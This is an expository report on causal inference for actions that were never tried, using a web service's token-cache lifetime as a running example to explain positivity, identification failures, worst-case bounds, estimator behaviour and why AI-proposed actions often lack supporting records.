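# Predicting the effects of actions that have never been tried

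## What it takes to learn an action's effect from records

Causal inference is the part of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, such as a drug's effect on blood pressure or a new setting's effect on how often a computer system fails. Much of it relies on records of past actions and what followed them, which can reveal an action's effect only where somebody took that action. This limit matters more once AI systems propose actions of their own. In the setting considered here, an AI system (an agent) proposes an action, a predictor forecasts its consequences, and an approver, who may be a person or another program, allows or refuses it. The predictor can be any model that makes such forecasts, from a regression fitted to logs to a large language model. Prediction becomes difficult when the agent proposes an action that no log, study or text pairs with its consequences.

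Suppose an agent runs a web service. Users log in and receive a token, a short string that proves who they are, and the service caches checked tokens so it doesn't have to contact the login server on every request. The agent can set how long a token stays cached. A longer lifetime means fewer checks, but the service may keep relying on out-of-date tokens, which makes requests fail. The logs cover lifetimes of 10, 30 and 60 minutes, each under both low and high load. High load occurs 40% of the time. At 60 minutes, 1% of requests fail under low load and 3.5% under high load, or 2% overall. The agent now proposes 240 minutes, and the approver wants to know what share of requests will fail.

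### Seeing an action and setting it

Statisticians put such a question in terms of potential outcomes, a notation that Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces to Neyman in 1923. We can divide the service's history into blocks of several hours during which load and lifetime stay fixed. Each block has one failure rate for every lifetime the agent could have chosen: Y(10), Y(30), Y(60) and Y(240). If the block ran at 60 minutes, the logs contain Y(60), and the other three can never be known. The effect of moving that block from 60 to 240 minutes is Y(240) − Y(60), and the logs can't contain both terms. Causal inference therefore mostly works with averages over blocks. The approver needs E[Y(240)], the average failure rate if the service ran at 240 minutes in every block.

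Even when the logs include blocks that ran at 60 minutes, the average failure rate of those blocks can differ from E[Y(60)]. Suppose operators tended to lengthen the lifetime when the service was busy, so that 75% of the blocks at 60 minutes were high-load blocks. The raw failure rate at 60 minutes is then 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 3.5%, or about 2.9%, whereas setting the lifetime to 60 minutes all the time gives 2%. Statisticians call this gap confounding, and load is the confounder because it influences both the choice of lifetime and failures. The distinction between setting a value and observing it is older than the current statistical literature. Heckman and Vytlacil (2007), in *Econometric Evaluation of Social Programs, Part I*, credit it to the Cowles group of economists, under the names "fixing" and "conditioning".

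### Three assumptions and a formula

Getting from what one sees to what one would get by setting takes three assumptions, which Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) groups together as identifiability conditions. (A quantity is identified when the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions together fix it uniquely.)

Consistency means that the recorded failure rate for a block run at 60 minutes is that block's Y(60). This requires "60 minutes" to name a single action. If operators sometimes changed the lifetime by a live edit and sometimes by a restart that emptied the cache, the logs mix two actions under one label. Ding pairs consistency with no interference, meaning that one block's outcome must not depend on another block's setting. Tokens cached at the end of one block can survive into the next, so blocks have to be long compared with the lifetime. A block of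 several hours is long enough for a lifetime of 10 minutes but not for one of 240 minutes.

Unconfoundedness means that, given the recorded circumstances (load, in the example), the choice of action is unrelated to what its outcome would be. The assumption fails if operators also based their choice on something the logs omit, such as a warning that the login server was about to go down for maintenance. The logs would not show this, and Ding calls the assumption fundamentally untestable.

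The remaining assumption, positivity, is that every action of interest has a chance above zero of being taken in every circumstance of interest. In symbols, P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for each circumstance x that occurs, where A is the action and X the circumstances. Some authors call this "overlap" or "common support". The support is the set of action and circumstance pairs that the data could contain. An action is unsupported if the support does not include it in the circumstances where it would be taken.

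Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, derive the standard formula line by line and name the assumption behind each step. With Y for the recorded failure rate and Σₓ for a sum over circumstances, it runs:

E[Y(a)] = Σₓ E[Y(a) | X = x] · P(X = x)

= Σₓ E[Y(a) | A = a, X = x] · P(X = x)

= Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x] · P(X = x)

The top line needs no causal assumption, since an overall average is the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. The middle line restricts each group to the blocks that took action a. Unconfoundedness justifies this because, among high-load blocks, those that ran at 60 minutes are a fair sample of all high-load blocks with respect to Y(60). Positivity guarantees that each group contains such blocks. Consistency then lets us replace the potential outcome with the recorded one. The bottom line is the adjustment formula, also known as the g-formula,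 and for 60 minutes it gives 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3.5% = 2%. The weights are the shares of low and high load over the whole life of the service. The raw 2.9% wrongly weighted the same two failure rates by the load shares among only the blocks that ran at 60 minutes.

Weights of this kind can reverse a conclusion. Ding works through a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, in which treatment 1 succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%) and its rival in 289 of 350 (83%). Yet treatment 1 did better among patients with smaller stones, 93% against 87%, and also among those with larger stones, 73% against 69%. It looked worse overall because 77% of the patients with larger stones had received it, against 24% of those with smaller ones. Put both treatments on the same mix of patients, as the g-formula does, and the totals change places, to about 83% for treatment 1 and 78% for its rival. (This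 takes stone size to be the only confounder.)

### The empty row

For the agent's proposal the formula has nothing to work on.

| Token lifetime | Low load (60% of the time) | High load (40% of the time) | Average by the g-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | in the logs | in the logs | computable |
| 30 minutes | in the logs | in the logs | computable |
| 60 minutes | 1% fail | 3.5% fail | 2% |
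| 240 minutes | no records | no records | undefined |

The entry for 240 minutes under high load should be the average failure rate of the high-load blocks that ran at 240 minutes, but there are no such blocks. Zivich and colleagues note that, in general, the conditional mean in the formula is undefined where an action could not have occurred. This is a different problem from a wide margin of error. A program that computes the entry directly from the logs divides zero by zero. A fitted curve returns a number for 240 minutes as readily as for 60, but the number for 240 is an extrapolation that depends on the curve's assumed shape.

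How bad an empty row is depends on why it is empty. If the configuration menu offered only 10, 30 and 60 minutes, no amount of logging could have produced a record at 240, and the violation of positivity is structural. If operators did pick 240 now and then but the logs happen to contain no such record, the violation is practical, and longer logs would eventually include one. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the table alone. Zivich and colleagues show this with an invented sample of 246 people, in which one subgroup of 15 contains nobody who went without the action. Perhaps members of that subgroup could not go without it, or perhaps 1% of them do, in which case a sample of 15 would miss them all about 86% of the time. Deciding between these explanations requires background knowledge, which the approver of a web service change can often get by looking at the menu.

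Anyone who looks at the records can at least see that the row is empty. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, a study of churchgoing and well-being, identifies positivity as the only one of the three assumptions that researchers can check directly against the data. Yet *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 of them (68%) never mentioned positivity and only seven mentioned or checked all three assumptions. Studies that used reinforcement learning, which derives a treatment rule from recorded decisions and their results, were generally more likely to omit the assumptions.

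Reasoning from a diagram of the causal relations, as a second tradition in causal inference does, doesn't help either. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) examines a 2019 algorithm by Lee and colleagues for determining which effects can be computed from a given diagram and given data. The algorithm's guarantees ignored positivity, and they don't hold when that condition is required.

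A lifetime in minutes can take any value, so finite logs have no records for almost all values, including 45 minutes. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, therefore treat some extrapolation as unavoidable for continuous actions and ask whether enough data lie near the value in question. For 45 minutes, which has logs on either side, the answer may well be yes. It is less likely to be yes for 240 minutes, which is four times the longest lifetime on record.

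Ring and Schomaker also stress that positivity depends on the question being asked. If a plan gives women a 5 g dose and men 3 g, the records need to cover women at 5 g and men at 3 g, but not men at 5 g. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* gives the general rule that the recorded process must have been able to assign whatever the plan could assign in the same circumstance. A plan of 60 minutes under low load and 10 under high load meets this rule. Restricting the 240 minutes to low load, which an agent might offer as a compromise, halves the number of missing entries but still fails, because the records have no case of 240 minutes under low load.

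### Confounding and missing support

Confounding is only part of the problem here, and the usual remedy for it is a randomised trial. Suppose the operators run one, choosing 10, 30 or 60 minutes at random at the start of each block, whatever the load. About 40% of the blocks at every setting now have high load, and the failure rate at 60 minutes comes out near 2% without adjustment. Randomisation also deals with confounders that nobody recorded, which the g-formula cannot do.

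A simulation by Ding shows how much this can matter. He generates 500 patients for whom a treatment is harmful on average, with an effect of about −0.5. A "perfect doctor" who knows the effect on each patient treats only those whom the treatment will not harm, and the treated then appear better off than the untreated by 2.17. A doctor who doesn't know these effects and decides by flipping a coin gets a difference of −0.55, which is close to the true average effect.

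The trial removes confounding but does not fix missing support. The draw never picks 240 minutes, so running ten times as many blocks would make the figures for the three old settings more precise and still leave the row at 240 blank. Such data are provably compatible with very different failure rates at 240. Adding 240 to the draw would fill the row, but it would mean taking the action on live traffic, which the approver has not yet permitted.

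Unconfoundedness can also hold when positivity fails. Suppose a script always set 10 minutes under low load and 60 under high load. Load alone then determines the lifetime, so no hidden factor can influence it, and unconfoundedness holds automatically. Positivity fails completely because the logs have no block at 60 minutes under low load and none at 10 under high load. Ding's real cases have this form. In one, American students received a Certificate of Merit if their test score passed a threshold. Researchers can still compare students just above the threshold with students just below it, but they must assume that outcomes would have varied smoothly across the threshold, and they learn the effect only at the threshold.

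Recording more circumstances makes unconfoundedness easier to believe, because fewer common causes stay hidden. But it also divides the logs into smaller cells, which makes positivity more likely to fail. If the blocks are divided by load, weekday, region and software version, some cells will have no records at 60 minutes, even though that is an ordinary setting. Ding takes this point from D'Amour and colleagues (2021), who showed that positivity becomes a very strong requirement when many circumstances are recorded.

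### Where untried actions sit among policy questions

The economists Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, name three central tasks of their field: evaluating the effects of public policies, forecasting those effects in new environments, and predicting the effects of policies never tried. At the web service, working out what 60 minutes did is the first task. Applying the result to a second site, where high load occurs 70% of the time, is the second. If the failure rates for each load level are the same there, the predicted failure rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 3.5%, or 2.75%. Predicting the effect of 240 minutes is the third task, which is also the subject of this report.

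Which of the last two tasks a predictor faces depends on the records available. If another service had run at 240 minutes and published its failure rates, the approver would have to work out how those results transfer to their own site, which is already difficult. The action counts as never tried only when no such record is available to the predictor.

The labels for these tasks vary across the literature, which can confuse readers. *Marginal treatment effects*, a textbook chapter that follows Heckman and Vytlacil's 2007 version, numbers the tasks P-1 to P-3 and describes forecasting untried policies as the most ambitious. *Econometric Causality*, Heckman's 2022 lecture notes for his Chicago course, still lists untried policies as P3. *Econometric Policy Analysis*, his 2023 notes, adds understanding mechanisms as P2 and moves untried policies to P4, though one table still labels them P3.

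Heckman and Vytlacil observed in 2005 that most work on treatment effects concentrates on policies already in place. According to Heckman's notes, that approach can evaluate untried policies only through demonstration programmes, which put a policy into effect to test what it does. The alternative is to use theory. Heckman and Vytlacil give the example of a place that has never charged tuition and is considering it. If students respond to tuition as they respond to some other cost that varied in the past, one can forecast enrolment from their response to that cost. The enrolment records cannot be used to test this assumption, because nobody in them ever paid tuition.

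## Why data cannot settle the effect of an untried action

For the token cache, we can go further than in the tuition example and prove that the logs don't determine the failure rate at a token lifetime of 240 minutes. To do this, we describe two services that produce the same logs but fail at very different rates at that lifetime. Suppose the logs, once adjusted for load with the g-formula, give average failure rates of 1.2% at 10 minutes, 1.4% at 30 and 2% at 60. Suppose also that every check with the login server renews the token, so at a lifetime of 60 minutes the service never relies on a token more than an hour old.

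### Two worlds with the same logs

In world A, tokens stay valid all day. The failure rate has levelled off by a cache time of 60 minutes, and at 240 minutes 2% of requests fail. In world B, tokens expire 120 minutes after the login server issues them. A service that caches them for 240 minutes keeps using expired tokens for up to two hours, and 40% of requests fail. At cache times of 10, 30 and 60 minutes, no token gets old enough to expire, so world B behaves like world A.

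To see that no log can separate the two, write down the probability of a single log entry with load x, lifetime a and failure rate y:

P(x) · π(a | x) · P(y | a, x)

Here π is the logging policy, the rule (human or automatic) that picked the recorded actions, and π(a | x) is the chance that it picked action a in circumstance x. The two worlds have the same mix of loads, the same logging policy and the same failure rates at the three old settings. They differ only in P(y | 240, x), which the formula multiplies by π(240 | x) = 0. Every possible log therefore has the same probability in world A as in world B, however many blocks it covers.

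Any method of analysis depends only on the logs, so it gives the same answers with the same frequencies in both worlds. Let T be the failure rate that some method computes for 240 minutes. The distances from T to 2% and to 40% always add up to at least 38 percentage points, so in one of the two worlds the method is wrong by at least 19 points on average. Likewise, a statistical test that raises an alarm 95% of the time in world B also raises one 95% of the time in world A. An interval that contains the true value 95% of the time in each world must contain both 2% and 40%, and so be at least 38 points wide, at least 90% of the time.

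The login server's configuration file would be enough to tell the worlds apart because it describes the mechanism. Logs recorded at the old settings don't contain that information, however many there are.

The argument applies to any prediction method, so a larger or more flexible predictor has the same limitation. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a preprint on learned models that predict a system's next state from its present state and an action, states that training on recorded transitions recovers the average outcome of an imposed action if unconfoundedness and positivity hold. Its impossibility proof concerns a harder question, which is what would have happened in one particular past event under a different action. Suppose the outcome of action a is a random number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome of a′ could be U again, or it could be 1 − U. Both actions produce evenly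 spread outcomes in either case, so unlimited records of both can't show which rule holds. For 240 minutes, the logs don't even determine the average outcome.

### Worst-case bounds

World B's 40% was arbitrary. Any failure rate from 0 to 100% at 240 minutes would fit the logs, so without further assumptions the logs cannot narrow that range. This is a case of partial identification, in which data and assumptions determine a range for the effect but not a single value.

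Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024) give the general calculation in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* and describe it as an analogue of bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Off-policy evaluation uses logs collected under one rule for choosing actions to estimate how another rule would do. The paper's calculation splits the proposed rule's average outcome into ψ₁, the contribution of cases where the logging rule could have taken the proposed action, and ψ₂, the contribution of cases where it could not. The logs identify ψ₁. Bounding ψ₂ requires only that the outcome lie between a lowest value ℓ and a highest value u. If q is the share of cases where the logging rule could not have taken the proposed action, ψ₂ lies between ℓ·q and u·q.

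Under the compromise of 240 minutes at low load and 60 at high load, high load contributes 0.4 × 3.5% = 1.4% to the overall failure rate, which can be estimated from the logs. Low load makes up 60% of the time and could contribute anything from 0 to 60%, so the overall failure rate lies between 1.4% and 61.4%. A rule that picks 240 minutes at random in one block out of twenty, and 60 in the rest, has a failure rate between 1.9% and 6.9%. This range is narrower only because the rule rarely uses the new setting, and we know no more about what that setting does.

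The range shrinks further only if one adds assumptions, such as a limit on how fast the failure rate can change, as Khan and colleagues go on to do.

### What the usual estimators return

In practice an approver is more likely to get a single number than a range of 0 to 100%, because the standard estimators are designed to produce one, though by different methods.

Inverse-propensity weighting uses the recorded outcomes directly, reweighting them to correct for the logging policy. The propensity π(a | x) is the chance that the policy took action a in circumstance x, and each block that ran at a gets the weight 1/π(a | x). In a log of 1,000 blocks, 600 had low load and 400 had high load. Operators ran 60 of the low-load blocks (10%) and 180 of the high-load blocks (45%) at 60 minutes, which gives the 75% share of high load in the earlier example. Each of these low-load blocks has weight 10,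 and each high-load block has weight about 2.2. The weighted sum is 60 × 10 × 1% + 180 × 2.2 × 3.5%, or about 20, and dividing by 1,000 blocks gives the correct 2%.

At 240 minutes the propensity is zero, so the weight is one divided by zero. Zivich and colleagues point out that the estimator then has no value. Software can hide this, because a program that selects the blocks with the proposed action and then adds up their weighted failure rates has nothing to add and returns a failure rate of 0%.

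Regression fits a curve to the recorded outcomes and reads the prediction off it. It never divides by zero, so its failure is harder to notice. The four curves below are fitted to the three averages in the logs.

| Fitted model | Largest miss on the logs | Prediction at 50 minutes | Prediction at 240 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.08 points | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Spline that continues straight after the last point | none | 1.8% | 6.1% |
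| Spline that keeps curving after the last point | none | 1.8% | 13.2% |
| Decision tree | none | 2.0% | 2.0% |

(A spline is a smooth curve through the points. With only three points, the one that keeps curving is a parabola. A decision tree divides the lifetimes into ranges and predicts the recorded average within each, so above 45 minutes it predicts 2% for ever.)

All four models match the logs almost perfectly. Their predictions lie within a quarter of a point of each other at 50 minutes but span eleven points at 240. The tree is exactly right in world A, but only because it predicts the same failure rate for 60 minutes and anything longer. In world B all four are wrong by more than 26 points. Testing the models on held-out log entries wouldn't help to choose among them, because those entries also come from 10, 30 and 60 minutes.

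*The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Porter's 2011 Berkeley dissertation, gives a simple example of what a regression has to assume. If no woman in the data received a treatment, the average effect over men and women can be identified by assuming that the treatment works equally well in both. Porter calls such assumptions particularly dangerous and says they should be made only with solid background knowledge. Khan and colleagues call the corresponding assumption in their field, that a model extrapolates accurately beyond the logging policy, strong and unverifiable.

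Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. They start from the regression's prediction for every block and add the weighted average of its errors on the blocks that did take the action. Suppose a poor regression predicts 3% at 60 minutes whatever the load, which is 2 points too high under low load and half a point too low under high load. With the weights above, the correction is (60 × 10 × −2 + 180 × 2.2 × 0.5)/1,000, or −1 point, which brings the estimate back to 2%. If positivity holds, such an estimator converges on the right answer when either the regression or the propensities are right.

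At 240 minutes there are no errors to average, because no block took the action. The estimate is therefore just the regression's prediction, which is 4.9% with the line and 2% with the tree. Porter states the general result that, without positivity, a doubly robust estimator depends entirely on its outcome model.

Flexible machine learning doesn't remove the need for assumptions, as Zivich and colleagues show with their invented sample of 246 people. They estimate the propensities with a random forest, an average of many decision trees. If every final group in a tree must contain at least ten people, the forest merges the subgroup that caused the trouble with others and gives nearly the same propensities as a simple formula. If five people are enough, the forest can estimate that subgroup's chance of going without the action as zero, and the weighting estimator divides by zero again. Whether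 the analyst gets an answer therefore depends on a software setting, and the forest's answer is valid only if the subgroup resembles the groups it was merged with.

### Why rare actions are almost as bad as absent ones

The argument so far concerned a structural violation. If 240 minutes could have been chosen, the violation is only practical, and the two-worlds argument fails because enough logging would eventually tell A from B. Zivich and colleagues describe a structural violation as a problem of identifiability and a practical one as a problem of estimability, meaning whether finite data can give a stable estimate of the quantity. A remedy for a structural violation also works for a practical one, but not the other way round. More data can't fully fix even a practical violation if a recorded circumstance is continuous, such as exact load in requests per second, because no finite sample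 contains every combination of circumstances.

The distinction between the two kinds can also be unclear. Zivich and colleagues give the example of penicillin for patients with a recorded allergy to it. Doctors sometimes prescribe it by mistake, so the probability of treatment isn't strictly zero, but Zivich and colleagues still regard the violation as structural. For this reason, their formal condition requires every probability of treatment to exceed some fixed positive number.

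Waiting for operators to choose 240 minutes by accident is also slow. If they did so in one of every thousand high-load blocks, it would take about 3,000 such blocks to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once. With six-hour blocks and high load 40% of the time, collecting that many would take about five years.

A known limit on precision makes the point general. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, state it for the average effect of choosing action 1 over action 0. In large samples of n records, and without assumptions about the shape of the outcome model, the variance of a well-behaved estimator cannot fall below

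(1/n) · E[ var(Y(1) | X)/e(X) + var(Y(0) | X)/(1 − e(X)) + (τ(X) − τ)² ]

where e(X) is the propensity of action 1, τ(X) is the average effect in circumstance X and τ is the overall average effect. The propensity sits in the denominator. Read action 1 as 240 minutes and suppose the chance of it falls from one in two to one in a thousand. The first fraction becomes 500 times larger, and the operators need 500 times as many blocks to hold that part of the variance where it was. As the chance approaches zero, the bound grows without limit.

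So a nonzero chance of each action is enough to identify an effect but not to estimate it reliably. Estimators of this kind need strict overlap, meaning that the propensity stays between some fixed η and 1 − η in every circumstance. D'Amour and colleagues prove that this condition is demanding. Under strict overlap, no classifier can use the circumstances to predict the logging policy's action with accuracy above 1 − η. If a classifier can predict operators' choices with 99% accuracy, then η is at most 1%, and some blocks had almost no chance of getting the other action. If a single recorded circumstance follows a bell curve among the cases that received the action and another among those that did not, strict overlap holds only when the two curves are identical.

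A shortage of records shows up in the margin of error only up to a point. If just one of the 400 high-load blocks ran at 240 minutes, its weight is 400 and its failure rate alone becomes the estimate for high load, which anyone who inspects the weights will notice. If no high-load block ran at 240 minutes, there is no weight to inspect. Porter describes how the variance can drop while the bias rises quickly as the number of cases with the rare action falls from a few to none.

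### Diagnosing the problem by simulation

Because the margin of error can mislead, Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, recommend a separate check on bias, the parametric bootstrap. The analyst fits a model of the circumstances, the choice of action and the outcome, then draws many artificial data sets from it. The true effect in the fitted model is known, so the analyst can run the estimator on each data set and compare the average estimate with the true effect. The difference is an estimate of bias. Porter, in a chapter that closely follows the article, suggests treating it as a red flag if it is as large as the standard error, or if correcting for it would change the conclusion.

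Porter tested the bootstrap check on simulated data. In one simulation of 1,000 records, the true effect was 1 and some propensities were as low as 0.001. With correct models, which nobody can guarantee in practice, weighting gave an average estimate about 0.54 too high, while regression was almost unbiased. Analysts often limit large weights by truncation, which here means replacing any propensity below 0.1 with 0.1 and any above 0.9 with 0.9. Truncation cut the variance of the weighting estimator from 0.69 to 0.04 but raised its bias to 1.94. Someone who looked only at the variance would have concluded that the estimate had improved. The bootstrap detected 78% of the bias before truncation and 98% after it, and it gave a warning in all ten data sets that Porter examined.

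The bootstrap did worse in a smaller simulation, with 200 records and an action almost perfectly correlated with one of the circumstances. The true effect was 0.29, and the bias ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 depending on the estimator, even with correct models. The bootstrap recovered about a third of that bias for three of the four estimators and 58% for the fourth.

Porter also applies it to 401 cases in which HIV patients started a new drug combination containing lopinavir, to estimate how much a mutation in the virus weakens the response. For a mutation present in 25% of cases, two estimators agreed on a loss of about 0.65 on the log₁₀ scale of viral load, and the estimated bias was negligible. Another mutation was present in only about four cases (1%). For this one, a doubly robust method estimated a loss of 2.85, which means a viral load some 700 times higher, with a standard error of 0.14.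 The bootstrap put the bias at −0.37, more than twice that standard error. When Porter recomputed the standard error by resampling the actual records, it was 2.77. The analysis therefore gave essentially no information about the mutation's effect, not even its direction.

When the outcome model is the straight line, the check cannot detect the regression's bias at 240 minutes, the agent's proposal. The true failure rate at 240 in the artificial world is 4.9%, because the line sets it, and none of the artificial logs contains a block at 240. A line fitted to each log again gives about 4.9% on average, so the estimated bias of the regression is zero in both world A and world B. Porter advises running the check on the weighting estimator as well, whichever estimator one prefers. This is a partial safeguard, since weighting cannot use the line.

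### Answering a different question

If the records are not enough to answer the original question, an analyst can replace it with one they are enough to answer. Petersen and colleagues review four ways to do this and describe each as moving away from the original question to gain identifiability.

The most common remedy is trimming, which drops the circumstances where some action had little or no chance of being taken. If operators had tried 240 minutes under low load but never under high load, trimming would give an effect for low load only. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) warns that the remaining cases may not represent the population of interest, and *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a review for anthropologists, makes the same point about weighting schemes that favour well-covered cases. An approver deciding on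 round-the-clock operation would learn nothing about the effect during the 40% of the time when load is high.

Analysts can also adjust for fewer circumstances. If adjusting for load leaves the cells empty, they can ignore load, but then the confounding returns and the estimate for 60 minutes rises from 2% to 2.9%. Or they can restrict the range of actions, for instance by estimating the curve only between 10 and 60 minutes, but that range excludes the proposal.

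The remaining option is to change the intervention, for example to a rule that applies the new action where it was possible and leaves the other cases alone. *Comparing causal parameters with many treatments and positivity violations* (2024), which uses claims data from dialysis providers in New York State, proposes trimmed effects that remain identified when positivity is violated. It also proves that some minimum of positivity is necessary for the effects of different treatments to be both identified and comparable. *Incremental causal effects* (2021) reviews policies that multiply the odds of an action by a fixed factor. Doubling the odds of 60 minutes would raise its use from 10% to about 18% of low-load blocks and from 45% to about 62% of high-load ones. Such policies need no positivity because they leave odds of zero at zero, which also means they would never assign 240 minutes.

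These methods are useful where the records cover part of the question. They don't help with the 240-minute proposal, because trimming removes every block, and a rule that applies 240 minutes only where operators might have chosen it never applies it. Zivich and colleagues note that if positivity fails in every circumstance, the only quantity still identified is the average outcome under the actions people took. At the web service, that is the failure rate under current practice, which the approver can calculate from the logs without causal inference.

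## Why AI-proposed actions so often lack records

The logs have no records at 240 minutes because no operator chose that setting. An AI system is likely to propose many actions without records. It can describe an action and its circumstances in so much detail that no past case matches, and it can combine familiar settings in ways nobody has tried. If it also searches for the action with the best forecast, the search favours actions with the least reliable forecasts, which tend to be the ones without records.

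### Detailed descriptions match few records

In the running example, load takes only two values. A real service also records memory use, request types, software versions and perhaps thousands of other measurements for each block, and a predictor can use them all. Dividing the logs by more circumstances leaves more cells empty, and D'Amour and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about comparing two actions. If strict overlap holds with some bound η, then the more circumstances the analyst records, the more alike the two groups of blocks have to be on average.

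With two groups of equal size and η = 0.1, every block has odds between 1 to 9 and 9 to 1 of getting the first action. By Bayes' theorem, no set of circumstances can be more than nine times as common in one group as in the other. This limits the χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, to 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4, or 7.11. The group averages of any quantity computed from the circumstances can therefore differ by at most √7.11 ≈ 2.67 standard deviations.

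That limit is loose for one measurement, but it also applies to sums of measurements. Suppose the groups differ by δ on each of p independent measurements, all with a standard deviation of 1. Their sums differ by pδ and have a standard deviation of √p, so they are √p·δ standard deviations apart. This can't exceed 2.67, so δ is at most 2.67/√p, which is 0.27 for 100 measurements and 0.027 for 10,000. If the measurements are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a component has its latest update, the groups can differ by at most 13 percentage points per fact with 100 facts and 1.3 with 10,000. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for the average size of the differences when some are larger than others.

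Operators who choose settings for a reason can easily produce larger differences than that. Trimming the logs to the well-covered blocks then removes much of the data. If a classifier can guess the operators' choice correctly 99% of the time, at most 10% of blocks can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, so trimming to that range discards at least 90% of them.

The limit tightens as a description gains separate information, not simply as it gets longer. If all 10,000 measurements rise and fall exactly with load, they amount to one measurement and the limit stays at 2.67.

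The theorem takes the two actions as given. Describing an action in more detail reduces the number of matching records more directly. Many blocks ran at "60 minutes", but far fewer ran at 60 minutes set by a live edit, on a Tuesday, on one software version, with two servers out of service. With enough detail, the description matches at most one past action.

### Grouping actions is a causal assumption

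Finding records that match an action requires ignoring some differences between cases, so whether the action is new depends on which differences the analyst assumes don't matter. This is a causal assumption because it concerns what affects the outcome, even if it enters the analysis as a column name in a spreadsheet.

Statisticians call this the problem of "versions of treatment". The live edit and the restart that empties the cache are two versions of "60 minutes". Suppose 1.5% of requests fail after a live edit and 4% after a restart, and that 80% of the 60-minute blocks began with a live edit. The logged failure rate is then 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 4%, or 2%. That is a correct forecast for someone who mixes the two methods as the operators did, but an agent that always restarts will have a failure rate of 4%.

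Now suppose the agent proposes 60 minutes by a method the operators never used, restarting the servers one at a time. This action has hundreds of records if the method doesn't affect the outcome, and none if it does. The logs can't show whether it does, because they contain no restarts of that kind, but an engineer who knows how the cache works might be able to tell.

Grouping circumstances works the same way. D'Amour and colleagues show that if operators looked only at load when they chose a lifetime, strict overlap for load guarantees strict overlap for everything else on record. But the effect is identified only if unconfoundedness holds given load alone, which they warn may be implausible. An analyst can instead summarise whatever affects the outcome and need overlap only in that summary, but must know that nothing outside the summary affects the outcome.

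Text is an extreme case, because almost no two long messages are identical. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask how an email's politeness affects the time to a reply. Adjusting for the whole text would account for topic and writing level, which may influence both tone and reply time. But the text also determines the tone, so given the full text, the probability that the email is polite is either 0 or 1, and positivity fails for every email.

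One solution is to discard the part of the text that depends on tone alone. What remains depends on other properties, such as topic, or on tone and those properties together, and it may no longer be enough to tell whether the email was polite. The analyst doesn't have to find these parts by hand. A language model learns to predict each email's reply time twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude, and the analyst adjusts for those two numbers instead of the text. If the two numbers still predict the tone almost perfectly, the analyst can see that positivity has failed. In experiments, a simpler method that averages the difference between the two predictions was badly biased, and its intervals almost never contained the true effect. The new method was much less biased, and its intervals contained the true effect much more often.

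The method assumes a particular causal diagram and that readers perceive the tone the writer intended. It estimates only the direct effect of tone, with the rest of the text held fixed, which is narrower than the original question. Under these assumptions, an email that nobody has sent before can still be a supported action if the records include polite and rude emails that are alike in the respects that matter. The method can't estimate the effect of a tone that no one in the records used.

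### Familiar parts in new combinations

An agent that manages a service will rarely change just one setting. Ten settings with three familiar values each have 59,049 combinations, and a log of 1,000 blocks covers fewer than 2% of them, even though each value may appear in hundreds of blocks.

The missing combinations can behave differently from their parts. Suppose a login server can issue tokens that last either all day or 45 minutes. Operators have often used the 45-minute tokens, but only with cache times of 10 or 30 minutes, and they have used a 60-minute cache time only with all-day tokens. The 45-minute tokens and the 60-minute cache time each have a long record of low failure rates. If an agent combines them, the service will keep using tokens for up to 15 minutes after they expire. A predictor that estimates the effect of each setting separately and adds the two will miss this, because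 adding them assumes that the settings don't interact. Biologists can test the same kind of assumption about two genes by switching both off at once.

Sequences of actions have the same problem. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues, 2026) studies 849 television advertisements from the 2020 US presidential campaign to learn how showing the candidate on screen affects viewers' ratings. It divides each advertisement into five-second segments and drops the first and last. The candidate appears in about half of the segments, so both presence and absence are common in any one segment. But a two-minute advertisement has 22 remaining segments, which allow about 4.2 million patterns of appearance, and almost none of those patterns occurs in the data.

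They therefore raise the probability that the candidate appears, in ways consistent with the patterns in real videos, instead of estimating the effect of a chosen pattern. They find that ratings go up. As with the other remedies that change the intervention, a campaign manager can learn from this whether more appearances would help on average, but not how well an unusual pattern would work. An AI agent's plans are also sequences, and five options at each of ten steps make almost ten million possible plans.

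### The search for the best forecast

The reasons given so far would apply to a proposal picked at random. But a planner usually compares many options and proposes the one with the best forecast, which makes a lack of records even more likely.

Suppose a planner compares 100 options, all truly worth zero. The predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the fifty options supported by data and 1 on the fifty that are not. All errors are independent, follow a bell curve and average zero, so no single forecast is biased. Researchers commonly assume that errors are larger where data are scarce. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for instance, warns that a model "may wildly extrapolate in these data-scarce regions".

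The results follow from the arithmetic of the largest of many random numbers:

| Options compared | Chance that the winner is unsupported | How much better the winner looks than it is, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 supported | none | 0.25 |
| 99 supported, 1 unsupported | about 40% | 0.54 |
| 50 supported, 50 unsupported | almost 100% | 2.2 |
| 50 supported, 500 unsupported | almost 100% | 3.0 |

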